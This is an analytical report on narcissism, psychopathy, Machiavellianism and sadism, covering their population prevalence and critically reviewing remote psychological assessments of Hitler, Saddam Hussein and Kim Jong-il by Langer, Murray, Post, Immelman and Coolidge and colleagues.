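# Dark Triad and Sadistic Traits in Twentieth-Century Dictators

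## What are the dark traits, and how common are they?

Psychologists and biographers have described many twentieth-century dictators as narcissists, psychopaths or sadists, mostly without having examined them. How common were these traits among dictators, and how reliable are these judgements? The answers matter for history, and they also bear on what to expect if one person gained control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

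In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams coined the term "dark triad" for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which tend to occur in the same people. Researchers later added sadism to make a "dark tetrad", and "dark traits" here means all four. Almost everybody has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an essay on dictators and the long-term danger they pose, point out that plenty of people flatter their superiors or enjoy an opponent's small mishap. Very few enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to secure their own position.

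### The four traits

A narcissist has an inflated sense of his own importance, needs a great deal of admiration and feels entitled to special treatment. A department head who puts his name on a junior colleague's discovery and then stops speaking to anyone who fails to congratulate him is showing narcissism. A chess champion who says she is the best player in her country may sound similar, but she isn't being narcissistic if she is right and doesn't need the applause. Narcissism is harder to recognize in rulers. A leader's portrait on every wall might feed his vanity, but it might also be a party's way of showing people who is in charge.

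Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. An example is someone who talks an elderly aunt out of her savings, feels nothing when she loses her house, and moves on to the next relative. A surgeon who cuts without flinching can look similar during an operation, but she stays calm to help the patient, and a death on the table will trouble her afterwards. Psychopathy is also distinct from criminality. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept, thought that many criminals were not psychopaths and that some psychopaths never broke the law, as Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) recount in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*.

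Machiavellianism, named after the Florentine political writer Niccolò Machiavelli, is a settled habit of manipulating people for one's own ends, usually with a low opinion of them. For example, an official might befriend a rival, note what he confides, and leak it the week a promotion comes up. A union negotiator who hides the lowest wage her members would accept also conceals something for gain, but everyone at the table expects her to. Machiavellians differ from psychopaths mainly in their patience, since psychopaths tend to spoil their own plans by acting on impulse. Some researchers doubt that the usual questionnaires distinguish the two traits at all.

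Sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering. A guard who keeps beating a prisoner after a confession because he enjoys it is a sadist. An interrogator who stops once the prisoner confesses may inflict the same injuries without enjoying it. The interrogator's violence is instrumental cruelty, which means harm inflicted to gain or keep something. Much of the argument about dictators is about which motive they had, since a written order to torture someone looks the same either way.

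### Traits and disorders

Traits vary by degree, like height, while a personality disorder is a psychiatric category whose criteria a person either meets or doesn't. In *Personality disorder*, a chapter of England's official mental health survey for 2023/24, Clery, David and colleagues describe these disorders in the usual way, as enduring patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that depart from what a culture expects, are inflexible, and lead to distress or impairment. They add that both the classification and the value of the diagnosis are disputed.

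A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder, for example, requires at least five of the nine criteria in the DSM-5, the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. *Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Gawda, 2026), a review of how common the disorder is, lists the criteria as grandiosity, fantasies of unlimited success or power, a belief in being special, a need for excessive admiration, entitlement, exploitation of others, lack of empathy, envy and arrogance. Someone who meets only four does not qualify, however severe those four are, and two people with the diagnosis may share only one criterion.

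The cutoff for psychopathy doesn't mark a natural boundary either. The standard instrument is the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained rater scores 20 items from an interview and files, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually classify people who score 30 or more as psychopaths, though some use a cutoff of 25 to identify a "subclinical" group. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, note that the cutoff of 30 has held up well in validation work. That supports a cutoff near 30, but it doesn't show that people who score 29 and 31 differ in kind. Most of the research that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed in 2021 favours the view that psychopathy is an extreme of normal personality, continuous with the rest of the range.

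The requirement of distress or impairment is also hard to apply to rulers. A man who humiliates his ministers and gets obedience in return may feel no distress about it, and it is hard to identify an impairment in someone who is running a country. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people are generally the least likely to be diagnosed, because they have good self-control and so have no reason to see a therapist and don't end up in prison. We can therefore infer very little about a dictator from the absence of a diagnosis, and the rate of a disorder in the population isn't quite the same as the rate of the dangerous trait.

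Narcissism is the only one of the four dark traits with its own disorder in the current DSM. Psychopathy appears there as a variant of antisocial personality disorder, and Machiavellianism has never been a diagnosis. The revised third edition (DSM-III-R, 1987) listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix of proposals that needed further study, but the fourth edition (1994) dropped it. Some questionnaires still include the category, which is why it appears in later ratings of dictators, although it was never an established diagnosis.

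### Malignant narcissism and the Dark Factor

In 1984 the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg described "malignant narcissism", which combines a core narcissistic personality disorder with antisocial behaviour, a deeply paranoid outlook, and sadism that the person doesn't regret and feels to be part of himself. Writers on tyranny often use the term, but a ruler who is vain, lawless and suspicious has only three of the four elements. Calling him a malignant narcissist also implies that he enjoys cruelty, which needs separate evidence. The concept is not an official diagnosis and has no agreed cut-off, so there is no population rate to compare anyone with.

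People who score high on a questionnaire for one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In 2018 Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a single underlying tendency, the Dark Factor or D, accounts for much of this overlap, just as psychologists use a general factor of intelligence to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. D is the tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, sometimes even for the sake of hurting them, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. A dictator who is ruthless and also sincerely believes in his cause can therefore fit this definition.

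Althaus and Baumann include egoism, moral disengagement and spitefulness in the D factor, as well as the dark tetrad. This breadth is a weakness for this report because two people can have the same D score, one because of entitlement and the other because of spite. The score alone doesn't show which of them enjoys seeing others in pain.

### How common the traits are

A claim that some share of dictators were psychopaths means little without a base rate, the share of a wider group who have the trait. Of the dark traits, psychopathy has the best prevalence data. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 2021 or earlier, covering 16 samples and 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The combined rate was 4.5%, but it varies considerably with the group studied and the instrument used.

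| Adults in the pooled studies | Rate of psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

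The PCL-R yields a much lower estimate partly because Robert Hare developed it with prisoners, and it includes items on juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and variety of crimes. A callous and manipulative person who has never been arrested loses points on all of these. One of the PCL-R samples, 224 Canadian men, also excluded anyone with antisocial or borderline personality disorder, and so probably left out some of the men most likely to score high. Most of the other instruments are self-report questionnaires, for which researchers choose the threshold.

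Several of the questionnaire studies set the threshold with a T score, a scale on which the population mean is 50 and the standard deviation 10. Gordts and colleagues, in Belgium, counted people above 70 as psychopaths, and Fritzon and colleagues, in Australia, counted people at 65 or above. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the population scores above 70 and about 6.7% above 65, however psychopathic the population is overall. Real scores are skewed and the norms often come from a different group, so actual results differ from these percentages, but the choice of threshold still determines a good part of any such prevalence figure.

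Rates vary with the kind of sample as well as the instrument. All the student samples used questionnaires, so the high rates among students partly overlap with the high rates from questionnaires. When Sanz-García and colleagues put both factors into one statistical model, the kind of sample still predicted the rate, while the instrument fell just short of significance, but 16 samples are too few to separate the two effects cleanly. The community figure of 1.9% seems the best baseline, since students and office staff are selected groups.

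The 2022 Spanish survey found even lower rates. Sanz-García and colleagues applied six definitions of psychopathy, drawn from rival theories, to 682 adults' answers to a general personality questionnaire. A trait counted as present if the person's score was at least one standard deviation from the average. Under most of the definitions, a person with three quarters of the relevant traits counted as a clinical case, and one with 60% as a subclinical case. About 0.55% of the sample, or roughly four people, were clinical cases, and about 1.65% were subclinical. Rates did not differ significantly between men and women, unlike in the pooled studies. This survey also used self-report, so self-report alone doesn't inflate the rate, and a strict rule again lowers it. Psychology students recruited the convenience sample from relatives and friends, and the clinical rate is based on only about four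 people.

Narcissistic personality disorder shows the effect of the diagnostic rule even more clearly. Gawda reports that 6.2% of the 34,653 American adults in one survey had the disorder. That count required five of the nine criteria, at least one of which had to cause trouble in social life or at work. In 2010 Timothy Trull and colleagues reanalysed the same survey, but required every criterion counted towards the diagnosis to cause distress or impairment. The rate fell to 1.0%.

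In the community surveys Gawda reviews, the rate ranges from zero in Britain, where interviewers found no case among 626 people, to about 7% in Poland and Turkey. It is 0.8% in Norway and 2.9% in Sweden, and the mean for Western countries is 1.23%. Gawda finds no sign that the rate has risen since the 1980s, and no support for the popular idea that individualist societies produce more narcissists.

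*The global epidemiology of personality disorder*, a large review from December 2025, casts doubt on the top of this range. It excludes self-report studies and puts the rate of all personality disorders combined at 5.2% in high-income countries and 4.1% in poorer ones. Even if the true figure in high-income countries is as high as 7.3%, the upper end of the review's estimate, a rate of 6.2% for narcissistic personality disorder alone can hardly come from the same standard. Pooled community surveys give about 1.9% for narcissistic personality disorder, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 5.6%, and that average uses the strict American count.

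Narcissism questionnaires can't establish whether someone has narcissistic personality disorder, because they partly measure something else. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* covers 123 people with an average of nearly three psychiatric diagnoses each. Their scores on the narcissism scales shared only 9% to 25% of their variance with the interviewers' diagnosis of the disorder. A high score indicates only that a person is more likely than others to have it.

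Sadism has no diagnosis that could be counted to show how common it is, and the most striking figure comes from a single questionnaire item. Moshagen and colleagues released the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item measure of the Dark Factor. One item says that the respondent would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Of those who answered it, 10.3% agreed and 6.4% strongly agreed, nearly 17% in all.

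These answers don't show that one person in six is a sadist. The item mentions "some people", and a respondent may well be thinking of a violent stepfather or an occupying army. It doesn't mention pleasure, and being ready to accept terrible consequences for the sake of someone else's pain sounds more like vengeance or spite. The wish for revenge is fairly common. In a 2021 German household survey, about 12% of respondents agreed to some extent that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. Some people will also have ticked the box carelessly or as a joke, while others will have hidden a wish they do have, and we can't tell which from a single item. A proper scale has items about enjoyment in many situations, so researchers can check whether the answers are consistent. In the same data, about 12% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, which is closer to callousness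 than to sadism, since a person can be untroubled by pain without seeking it out.

Machiavellianism has no agreed cut-off, so no one can give a population rate for it at all.

A calculation about dictators can reasonably start from a prevalence of about 2% for any one dark trait at a level that would worry a clinician. The estimates for psychopathy in community samples and narcissistic personality disorder in pooled surveys are both 1.9%, though with intervals that reach from about zero to above 5%. For sadism and Machiavellianism, the 2% is an assumption by analogy. The share of people above a T score of 70 is similar, at 2.3%, but this is not extra evidence because it follows from how T scores are constructed.

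The figures for separate traits can't simply be added, because some people have more than one. If each of the four traits occurs in 2% of people, the share with at least one could be anywhere from 2%, if the same people have all four, to 8%, if no one has more than one. The traits tend to occur together, so the actual share is probably well below 8%.

The base rate also depends on the reference class, the group from which it is drawn. Nearly all the dictators were men, and if men are between two and three times as likely as women to be psychopaths, as in the pooled studies, an overall rate of 2% means about 3% among men. The surveys come mostly from rich Western countries in recent decades, and none was done in the Georgia where Stalin grew up or in Mao's Hunan. A calculation that starts from 2% should be repeated at 1% and 5%, and a conclusion that holds at only one of these rates deserves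 little confidence.

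## How are rulers assessed from a distance, and what have the ratings found?

No psychologist ever gave Hitler or Stalin a personality test. Researchers have to assess such rulers from memoirs, speeches, news reports and the recollections of people who met them, and they infer traits from this material in different ways. Psychoanalysts interpret it, while coders match it to a list of criteria or count words in speeches. Other researchers ask people who have studied a ruler to fill in a questionnaire on his behalf.

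### The wartime reports on Hitler

In the spring of 1943, William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer what kind of person Hitler was and what he would do if the war went against him. Langer finished his analysis in eight months. According to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*, he interviewed everyone he could find who had met Hitler and collected more than 11,000 pages of data.

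Stein's *Background to A Psychological Profile of Adolph Hitler* reproduces Langer's later account of the work. After surveying the raw material and following the news, the team concluded that Hitler was in all probability a "neurotic psychopath". They then judged each piece of evidence partly by how well it fitted that diagnosis, and gave less weight to evidence that didn't seem to fit. This method made it hard for them to discover whether their first impression was wrong.

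Where there was no evidence, Langer relied on his experience with patients. He admitted in the preface to *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler* that this was not entirely satisfactory as science, but he saw no other feasible way. Hitler's childhood is the clearest example. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler described a peaceful home with a dutiful father and a loving mother. Langer distrusted this, partly because Hitler said so little else about his family, and partly because no patient with Hitler's traits had ever come from such a home. Elsewhere in *Mein Kampf*, Hitler described a poor family with five children and a drunken, violent father, and said he had witnessed such scenes hundreds of times. Langer believed that the Hitler household had also had five children and that the father drank. Hitler had few friends whose homes he could have visited, so Langer concluded that he was describing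 his own. He then used this conclusion to support stories from other sources that, he conceded, might otherwise be doubted.

Langer traced much of Hitler's adult character to his violent father. He argued that a boy with no father he could respect would look for a strong man to obey, identify with his mother, and grow up submissive and masochistic. Later he would hide this from himself by imitating the aggressor, but the imitation would never quite convince him, so each brutal act would have to be followed by a worse one. Langer also interpreted Hitler's mountain retreat, the Eagle's Nest, which visitors reached through a long tunnel and a lift, as a symbolic return to the womb.

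Henry Murray of the Harvard Psychological Clinic wrote a second report for the OSS, *Analysis of the Personality of Adolph Hitler* (Murray, 1943). He argued that Hitler had built his personality in reaction to early weakness and humiliation, and he looked for a hidden weakness behind whatever Hitler admired. He linked Hitler's praise of brute strength to a frail childhood, and his praise of pure blood and large families to mixed ancestry and impotence. He also argued that Hitler condemned in others the treachery, lying and warmongering he couldn't face in himself. If praising strength is a sign of weakness, it is hard to see what a strong man would praise, or what evidence could count against the theory.

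Murray also analysed some three thousand metaphors in *Mein Kampf* to reconstruct Hitler's sexual fantasies, and reported that someone who "claims to know" had later confirmed the result. He worked from an American translation and knew no German, according to the historian Rudolph Binion, who learned this when they had lunch. In *Hitler and Murray's Hitler* (2006), Binion calls the report useless for understanding Hitler's personality and lists dozens of errors in it. One is Murray's portrayal of Hitler's father as a coarse bully, which authentic testimony weighs decisively against. Another is the belief, shared by Langer, that the blindness that put Hitler in hospital in 1918 was hysterical, when it came from gas poisoning. A third is the claim that Hitler was a complete masochist, which rests on a single second-hand story.

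The two reports also can't confirm each other, because Langer's title page names Murray as a collaborator and both men relied on Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi politician. Binion regards Rauschning's published conversations with Hitler as made up.

Neither Langer nor Murray described Hitler as a psychopath in the modern sense. Langer called him a "neurotic psychopath", but psychiatrists of the time used that term loosely. Murray wrote that Hitler was "no healthy amoral brute". He believed that Hitler had suffered anxiety, dejection and nightmares after acts of unusual cruelty, such as the purge of 1934, and attributed these to a repressed conscience. Even if the nightmares were real, they are weak evidence of guilt, because fear of revenge could also give a man nightmares after he has had old comrades shot. Both reports do describe extreme grandiosity, and this finding depends least on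 psychoanalysis because there is plenty of evidence for it in Hitler's public statements.

Langer listed eight possible ends for Hitler and called suicide the most plausible. Murray listed nine and favoured insanity, a dramatic suicide or death at the front, so Binion is a little harsh in counting suicide as just one of nine possibilities. People often credit the reports with foreseeing Hitler's suicide, but both men knew that he had often threatened to kill himself, and taking such threats seriously doesn't require psychoanalysis. Both also expected a spectacular death, whereas Hitler shot himself with little ceremony. Langer thought a military revolt unlikely, but in July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the government.

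### Clinical profiles and coded news reports

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, joined the CIA in 1965 and founded its unit for analysing foreign leaders. Dekleva (2018), in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, describes how Post followed Langer's model and worked with a team that included psychiatrists, historians, anthropologists and intelligence analysts. They studied a leader's childhood, early adulthood, midlife and relationships, along with his speeches, writings and accounts from people who knew him. Their profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat helped President Carter prepare for the Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt.

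Post's best-known subject was Saddam Hussein, the dictator of Iraq. In *Explaining Saddam*, Post (1990) told a committee of the US House of Representatives on the eve of the Gulf War that many of its questions depended on Saddam's motives and perceptions. In the History News Network's report of Post's argument, Saddam's mother was so depressed that she tried to abort him and kill herself, and after the birth she sent him to an uncle. He returned to her at three, was abused by a stepfather, and left again at eight or nine. Post held that such a childhood produces a "wounded self", and that most people with that background become insecure and ineffective adults but a minority develop malignant narcissism. Post placed Saddam in that minority.

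If the same childhood usually leads to a timid adult and only occasionally to a tyrant, an assessor can tell which one he is looking at only from the adult's conduct. The stories about Saddam's early life, if true, may help to explain him, but they add almost nothing to the evidence that he was a malignant narcissist.

The label had also changed its meaning since Otto Kernberg introduced it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) listed its components as messianic ambition, absence of conscience, unconstrained aggression and a paranoid outlook. The paper's *TV and the Gulf War* quotes much the same description from Post's television appearance: no concern for other people's pain, a paranoid outlook and messianic dreams. Neither list includes the sadism in Kernberg's version, so readers can infer a good deal about Saddam's callousness from his diagnosis, but little about whether he enjoyed cruelty.

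Dekleva, who has written many such profiles and defends the practice, acknowledges that some of Post's predictions were wrong and that nobody has rigorously tested the profiles against outcomes. He also says that calling leaders narcissistic adds little, a bit like calling bright people smart.

Aubrey Immelman, a psychologist who directs a research unit on personality in politics, uses a more structured procedure. He collects media reports about a leader and converts them into a profile with the Millon Inventory of Diagnostic Criteria, which has 34 categories running from normal styles to disorders. He then interprets the profile using the inventory's manuals. The pattern he calls "dominant/asserting", for example, is also the sadistic one, so a modest score on it may reflect only bossiness.

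In March 2003, Immelman concluded in *Psychological Profile of Saddam Hussein* that Saddam was a malignant narcissist, as Post had. Nine months later, in *The Personality Profile of North Korea's Kim Jong-Il*, Immelman (2003) described Kim, who had ruled North Korea since 1994, as mainly narcissistic and histrionic (outgoing and attention-seeking), with a secondary antisocial pattern. Immelman found Kim's sadistic features "relatively unremarkable", described him as fraudulent, self-indulgent and averse to conflict, and stated that he was not a malignant narcissist.

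The method doesn't produce the same result for every dictator, which counts in its favour. But it still relies on journalism, and reporters in 2003 knew very little about Kim. The forecasts are also hard to score. Immelman thought Kim unlikely to use military force without provocation. In November 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people, but it claimed that the South had provoked it with a live-fire exercise. By then Immelman had also warned that Kim's reported stroke in 2008 might have changed his personality.

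### Scoring speech

Trait analysis of speech assesses leaders by what they say, without using their life story. Post's (2003) edited handbook, *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, covers such methods separately from full clinical portraits. The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed the best-known one. She prefers leaders' unprepared interview answers, since other people often write their speeches, and scores them for seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, focus on tasks rather than relationships, distrust of others, and bias towards one's own group.

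Each score is a proportion. For distrust, a coder marks every mention of people outside the leader's own group and notes whether the leader expresses doubt or suspicion about them. If he does so in 40 of 100 mentions, he scores 0.40. For complexity, the coder compares how often the leader uses qualifying words, such as "possibly", with how often he uses categorical ones, such as "absolutely". Hermann then compares the scores with those of other political leaders to see, for example, whether the leader is unusually suspicious for a politician. The questionnaire studies of dictators have no such comparison group.

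None of the seven traits is a dark trait, which limits their use here. High distrust and a strong need for power would fit a malignant narcissist, but also a capable leader of a small country with hostile neighbours. Leaders also choose their words for effect. One who enjoys torture is unlikely to say so in public, and one who did say so might be making a threat. Shaw (2003), in *Saddam Hussein*, built a profile from Saddam's speeches and interviews during the 1990 Gulf crisis, when he had every reason to sound unyielding, whatever he was like in private.

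Dekleva expected in 2018 that artificial intelligence would change how analysts study leaders. Language models can score far more text than human coders can. But a model that rates Hitler's personality has learned about him largely from historians and journalists, so its agreement with historians would not be independent confirmation.

### Asking informants

In *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, Coolidge and Segal (2009) object that evaluations like Post's usually give one person's opinion, seldom use standard measures and often ignore the official diagnoses. Their alternative is the informant rating, in which someone who knows or has studied a person answers a standard questionnaire about him.

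The researchers used the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, whose first author is the psychologist Frederick Coolidge. Informants rate 225 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly false" to "strongly true". Their answers add up to scores on 14 personality disorder scales and others, including schizophrenia, anger and memory problems. The researchers express each score as a T score, where 50 is average and 70 or more is a sign of a possible disorder, according to the manual. When there are several informants, the researchers average their scores into a consensus profile.

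The method has some support when used on ordinary people. In a study of married couples and their friends, people's ratings of themselves correlated at .51 with their spouses' ratings and at .36 with their friends'. Coolidge also had three daughters rate their mother, his grandmother, ten years after her death, and their ratings agreed at .56. But all these informants had known the person they rated for years.

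For *Understanding Madmen*, Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007) asked 19 academics to assess Hitler. Each had a university post, relevant publications and at least ten years of work on him. Those who didn't answer were sent two reminders. Eight replied, and five of them completed the inventory anonymously. Of the other three, one questioned the study's value and validity, one had lost interest in the subject, and one felt he was guessing too much for his answers to be worth anything. The consensus therefore comes from about a quarter of the experts invited, and probably from those most comfortable with the exercise.

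The researchers asked the raters to describe Hitler between the ages of 18 and 43, before he became chancellor, to exclude the effects of absolute power and possible drug use. Four personality disorder scales averaged above 70: paranoid at 78, antisocial at 78, narcissistic at 77 and sadistic at 76. If scores in the population followed a bell curve, only about one person in 200 would reach 76. The researchers had predicted that all four scores would be high.

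The experts' individual scores differed a good deal. Two experts rated narcissism at 67, below the cutoff, while another rated it at 86. Paranoid scores ran from 68 to 90, and passive-aggressive scores from 38 to 82.

The study's main figure for agreement between raters is a median correlation of .72 across all 38 scales. That figure is raised by scales that are easy to agree on, since anyone who has read a book about Hitler will rate him low on language difficulties and apathy and high on dangerousness. On the 14 personality disorder scales alone, the median falls to .55, and one historian's scores correlated with those of the other four at only .11, .15, .18 and .51. These correlations measure only whether raters scored the same scales higher and lower, so two raters could correlate perfectly even if one scored Hitler 15 points higher than the other on every scale.

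Still, the historians' agreement of .55 is almost exactly that of the three daughters, which is respectable for people who never met Hitler. But the daughters each had their own memories, while historians of Hitler read the same documents and one another's books, so the study can't show how much of the historians' agreement comes from Hitler himself and how much from the literature on him.

Some items required knowledge that no historian could have. Three of the five raters thought that Hitler was uncomfortable being a man, and two suspected that he wanted to be a woman. The scholar who refused because he was guessing seems to have had good reason.

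Coolidge and colleagues address some of these worries. They accept that agreement between raters doesn't guarantee the diagnoses are right, but call it a necessary step, and perhaps the only evidence of validity available for a dead man. They point out that five relatives would often be enough informants in a clinic. They also concede that the raters probably couldn't separate the Hitler of 1932 from the Hitler of the Holocaust, which matters a great deal because the sadism score is supposed to describe him before he held office. They also averaged the answers item by item instead of scale by scale, and the two profiles correlated at .99. Both averages use the same five raters, so this shows only that the averaging method makes little difference. Their suggestion that future studies recruit Nazi sympathisers and Holocaust deniers as raters is strange but sensible in principle, because agreement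 between people with opposite biases would be stronger evidence.

The other two studies used the same procedure with different informants. In a second 2007 paper, Coolidge and Segal had 11 Iraqis rate Saddam, and in 2009 a single South Korean psychiatrist rated Kim Jong-il.

| | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | 5 scholars | 11 Iraqis | 1 psychiatrist |
| Agreement on the 14 disorder scales | .55 (median) | .57 (mean) | – |
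| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Schizoid | 67.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Schizotypal | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.2 |
| Lowest of the 14 | 50.6 (self-defeating) | 59.4 (avoidant) | 52.6 (histrionic) |
| Psychotic thinking | 73.0 | 89.9 | 78.3 |

These figures come from the table in the 2009 paper. The paper's text gives Hitler scores 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on the top four scales, without explanation, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

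The Iraqi study looks like the strongest of the three because it had the most raters, and they were apparently the closest to their subject. The text of the 2009 paper describes them as people who "knew Hussein intimately" for a median of 24 years. Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship* repeats the phrase and treats these informants as the only ones in the three studies who had personal relationships with their subject.

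I doubt that most of the Iraqis who rated Saddam knew him personally. The 2009 paper's abstract describes them only as former Iraqi nationals with "an intimate knowledge" of him. In the same paper, the South Korean psychiatrist's "intimate and established knowledge" of Kim meant that he had published on Korean political psychology. Saddam was president for 24 years, from 1979 to 2003, so the median time the raters had known him fits people who had lived under his rule at least as well as it fits his friends. Living under a dictator teaches people a great deal about what he does, but it gives them no special view of whether he enjoys it. People who have left his country may also have strong reasons to think the worst of him.

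The raters seem to have judged Saddam harshly on everything. His lowest score on any of the 14 scales was 59.4, almost a standard deviation above average. He scored 67.5 for dependent personality disorder, which makes people cling to others and rely on them to make decisions for them, and 72.6 for schizoid personality disorder, which leaves people with no desire for close relationships. A simpler explanation than one man having both sets of traits, which is conceivable, is that the raters tended to agree with anything bad about him. His score for psychotic thinking was 89.9, four standard deviations above average, although Post, who had studied him for years and thought him extremely dangerous, said he was not insane.

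The study of Kim used only one informant, a psychiatrist, so agreement between raters could not be measured. A South Korean geneticist whom Coolidge knew found the psychiatrist, who was paid $100 and kept anonymous. He completed the English version of the questionnaire, which had norms from American adults. Coolidge and Segal say that they don't know how biased he was, that culture and translation may have affected the result, and that several informants, such as North Korean defectors, would have been better. They consider the single-opinion method inferior to that of their earlier studies. They also criticise Post for relying on a single opinion, although he did not use a questionnaire.

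Kim is the only ruler with comparable full profiles from two of the methods, and the profiles contradict each other. Immelman described him as outgoing and histrionic, with unremarkable sadistic features, and did not find him paranoid. The psychiatrist rated him highest on the sadistic and paranoid scales, high on schizoid withdrawal, and lowest on histrionic out of all 14 scales. Kim's reported stroke can't explain the difference, because the journal received Coolidge and Segal's paper four months earlier, in April 2008. The profiles also implied quite different advice for diplomats. Immelman thought that Kim avoided conflict and would respond to offers that served his ambitions, while Coolidge and Segal described a man who did not fear punishment and whose trust a negotiator would have to win in small steps.

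The two profiles match mainly on narcissism. This was also the safest trait to guess, because he had his own birth celebrated as a national event.

### Is there a "big six"?

Coolidge and Segal conclude from the three profiles that dictators may share a "big six": sadistic, paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic, schizoid and schizotypal. A schizoid person is detached and emotionally cold, and a schizotypal person has odd beliefs and perceptions and few close ties. All three men scored highest on these six of the 14 scales. Their full profiles also correlate highly in rank order, at .79 between Hitler and Saddam and .76 between Kim and each of the others.

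Hitler doesn't really fit the "big six" pattern. His schizoid and schizotypal averages are both about 67, below the inventory's cutoff of 70 and less than two points above the next scale, borderline. The schizoid average also depends heavily on one historian, who scored it at 85, while another gave 54. Without the score of 85, the average falls to about 63, and schizoid drops from fifth place to ninth. A "big four" would describe Hitler more accurately, and that is what the 2007 paper reported.

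Even the order of the six scales varies by dictator. When Coolidge and Segal compared only these scales, Kim's ranking correlated at .67 with Saddam's but only .20 with Hitler's.

A bigger problem is that the three studies include no ratings of ordinary rulers. To learn whether dictators have a distinctive profile, we would need to know how the same informants would score Churchill, de Gaulle or a lesser-known prime minister. Historians might give most successful politicians a T score of 65 for narcissism, which would make Hitler's 77 less striking than it looks against a sample of ordinary adults, or they might give them 50. The three dictators studied were also among the most hated men of the century, so they are a poor sample of dictators in general.

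An earlier comparison by the psychologist John Mayer, which Coolidge and colleagues describe, did include democratic leaders. In 1993 he proposed criteria for a dangerous leader and applied them to Hitler, Stalin and Saddam, and to Churchill, Eisenhower and George H. W. Bush. The dictators met far more of the criteria, but this was certain from the start because the criteria included murdering rivals, genocide, censorship, secret police and condoning torture. The comparison therefore confirms how the dictators behaved but provides no further evidence about their personalities.

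A milder version of this circularity may affect the questionnaires. If a historian rates Hitler as callous because of the killings, the score only restates what we already knew and can't help explain them. To avoid this, informants would need to rate conduct that has little to do with politics, such as how a ruler treated his friends, servants and animals, and not let later events influence their ratings. This may be impossible for someone as famous as Hitler.

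The psychotic scores are among the few questionnaire results that can be checked against other evidence, and they match it poorly. The researchers had predicted paranoid schizophrenia for Hitler, and took his scores of 69 on that scale and 73 for psychotic thinking as support. Binion, however, holds that psychiatric records that became available after the war refute that diagnosis. Coolidge and his co-authors ask how someone with such a disabling illness could have run a country. They answer that murderous people with schizophrenia, including Charles Manson and Jim Jones, have held great influence over groups, and that the paranoid type can leave the intellect largely intact. But running a cult is very different from running a government and an army for twelve years. The inventory may simply have counted Hitler's fanatical antisemitism as delusion.

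The inventory also lacks scales for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, though it has them for narcissism and sadism. Its antisocial scale overlaps with psychopathy but can't replace a psychopathy checklist. None of its scales measures patient, strategic manipulation, arguably the trait most needed to outlast rivals in a ruling party.

Even the sadism scores, which were Saddam's and Kim's highest, need careful interpretation. The scale follows the DSM-III-R criteria for sadistic personality disorder, which required at least four of eight features. These features include using violence to establish dominance, humiliating people in front of others, punishing subordinates unusually harshly, controlling people through fear and restricting their freedom. Only one of the eight is taking pleasure in other people's suffering. A dictator who showed the other seven to stay in power, and felt nothing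 while doing so, would still qualify for the diagnosis.

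## Were Hitler and Stalin narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic?

The questionnaire studies covered Hitler but not Stalin. Other evidence about both men's characters includes the many orders they signed and memoirs by people who worked with them, but its quality varies a lot. A signed order is good evidence of what a ruler wanted done. A secretary or minister who was present can describe the ruler's mood, but may have reasons to lie about it. Many of the best-known stories of cruelty are hearsay, some of it from enemies.

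### Hitler

Much of the evidence for Hitler's narcissism comes from his own statements. In November 1939 he told his senior commanders that, in all modesty, he had to call himself irreplaceable, and that the fate of the Reich depended on him alone. Prosecutors at Nuremberg had notes of the speech. Ian Kershaw's biography *Hitler, 1889–1936* (1998) describes him as believing in his own infallibility by 1936. Shortly after his troops marched into the Rhineland unopposed that year, he told a Munich crowd that he followed the path of Providence with the certainty of a sleepwalker.

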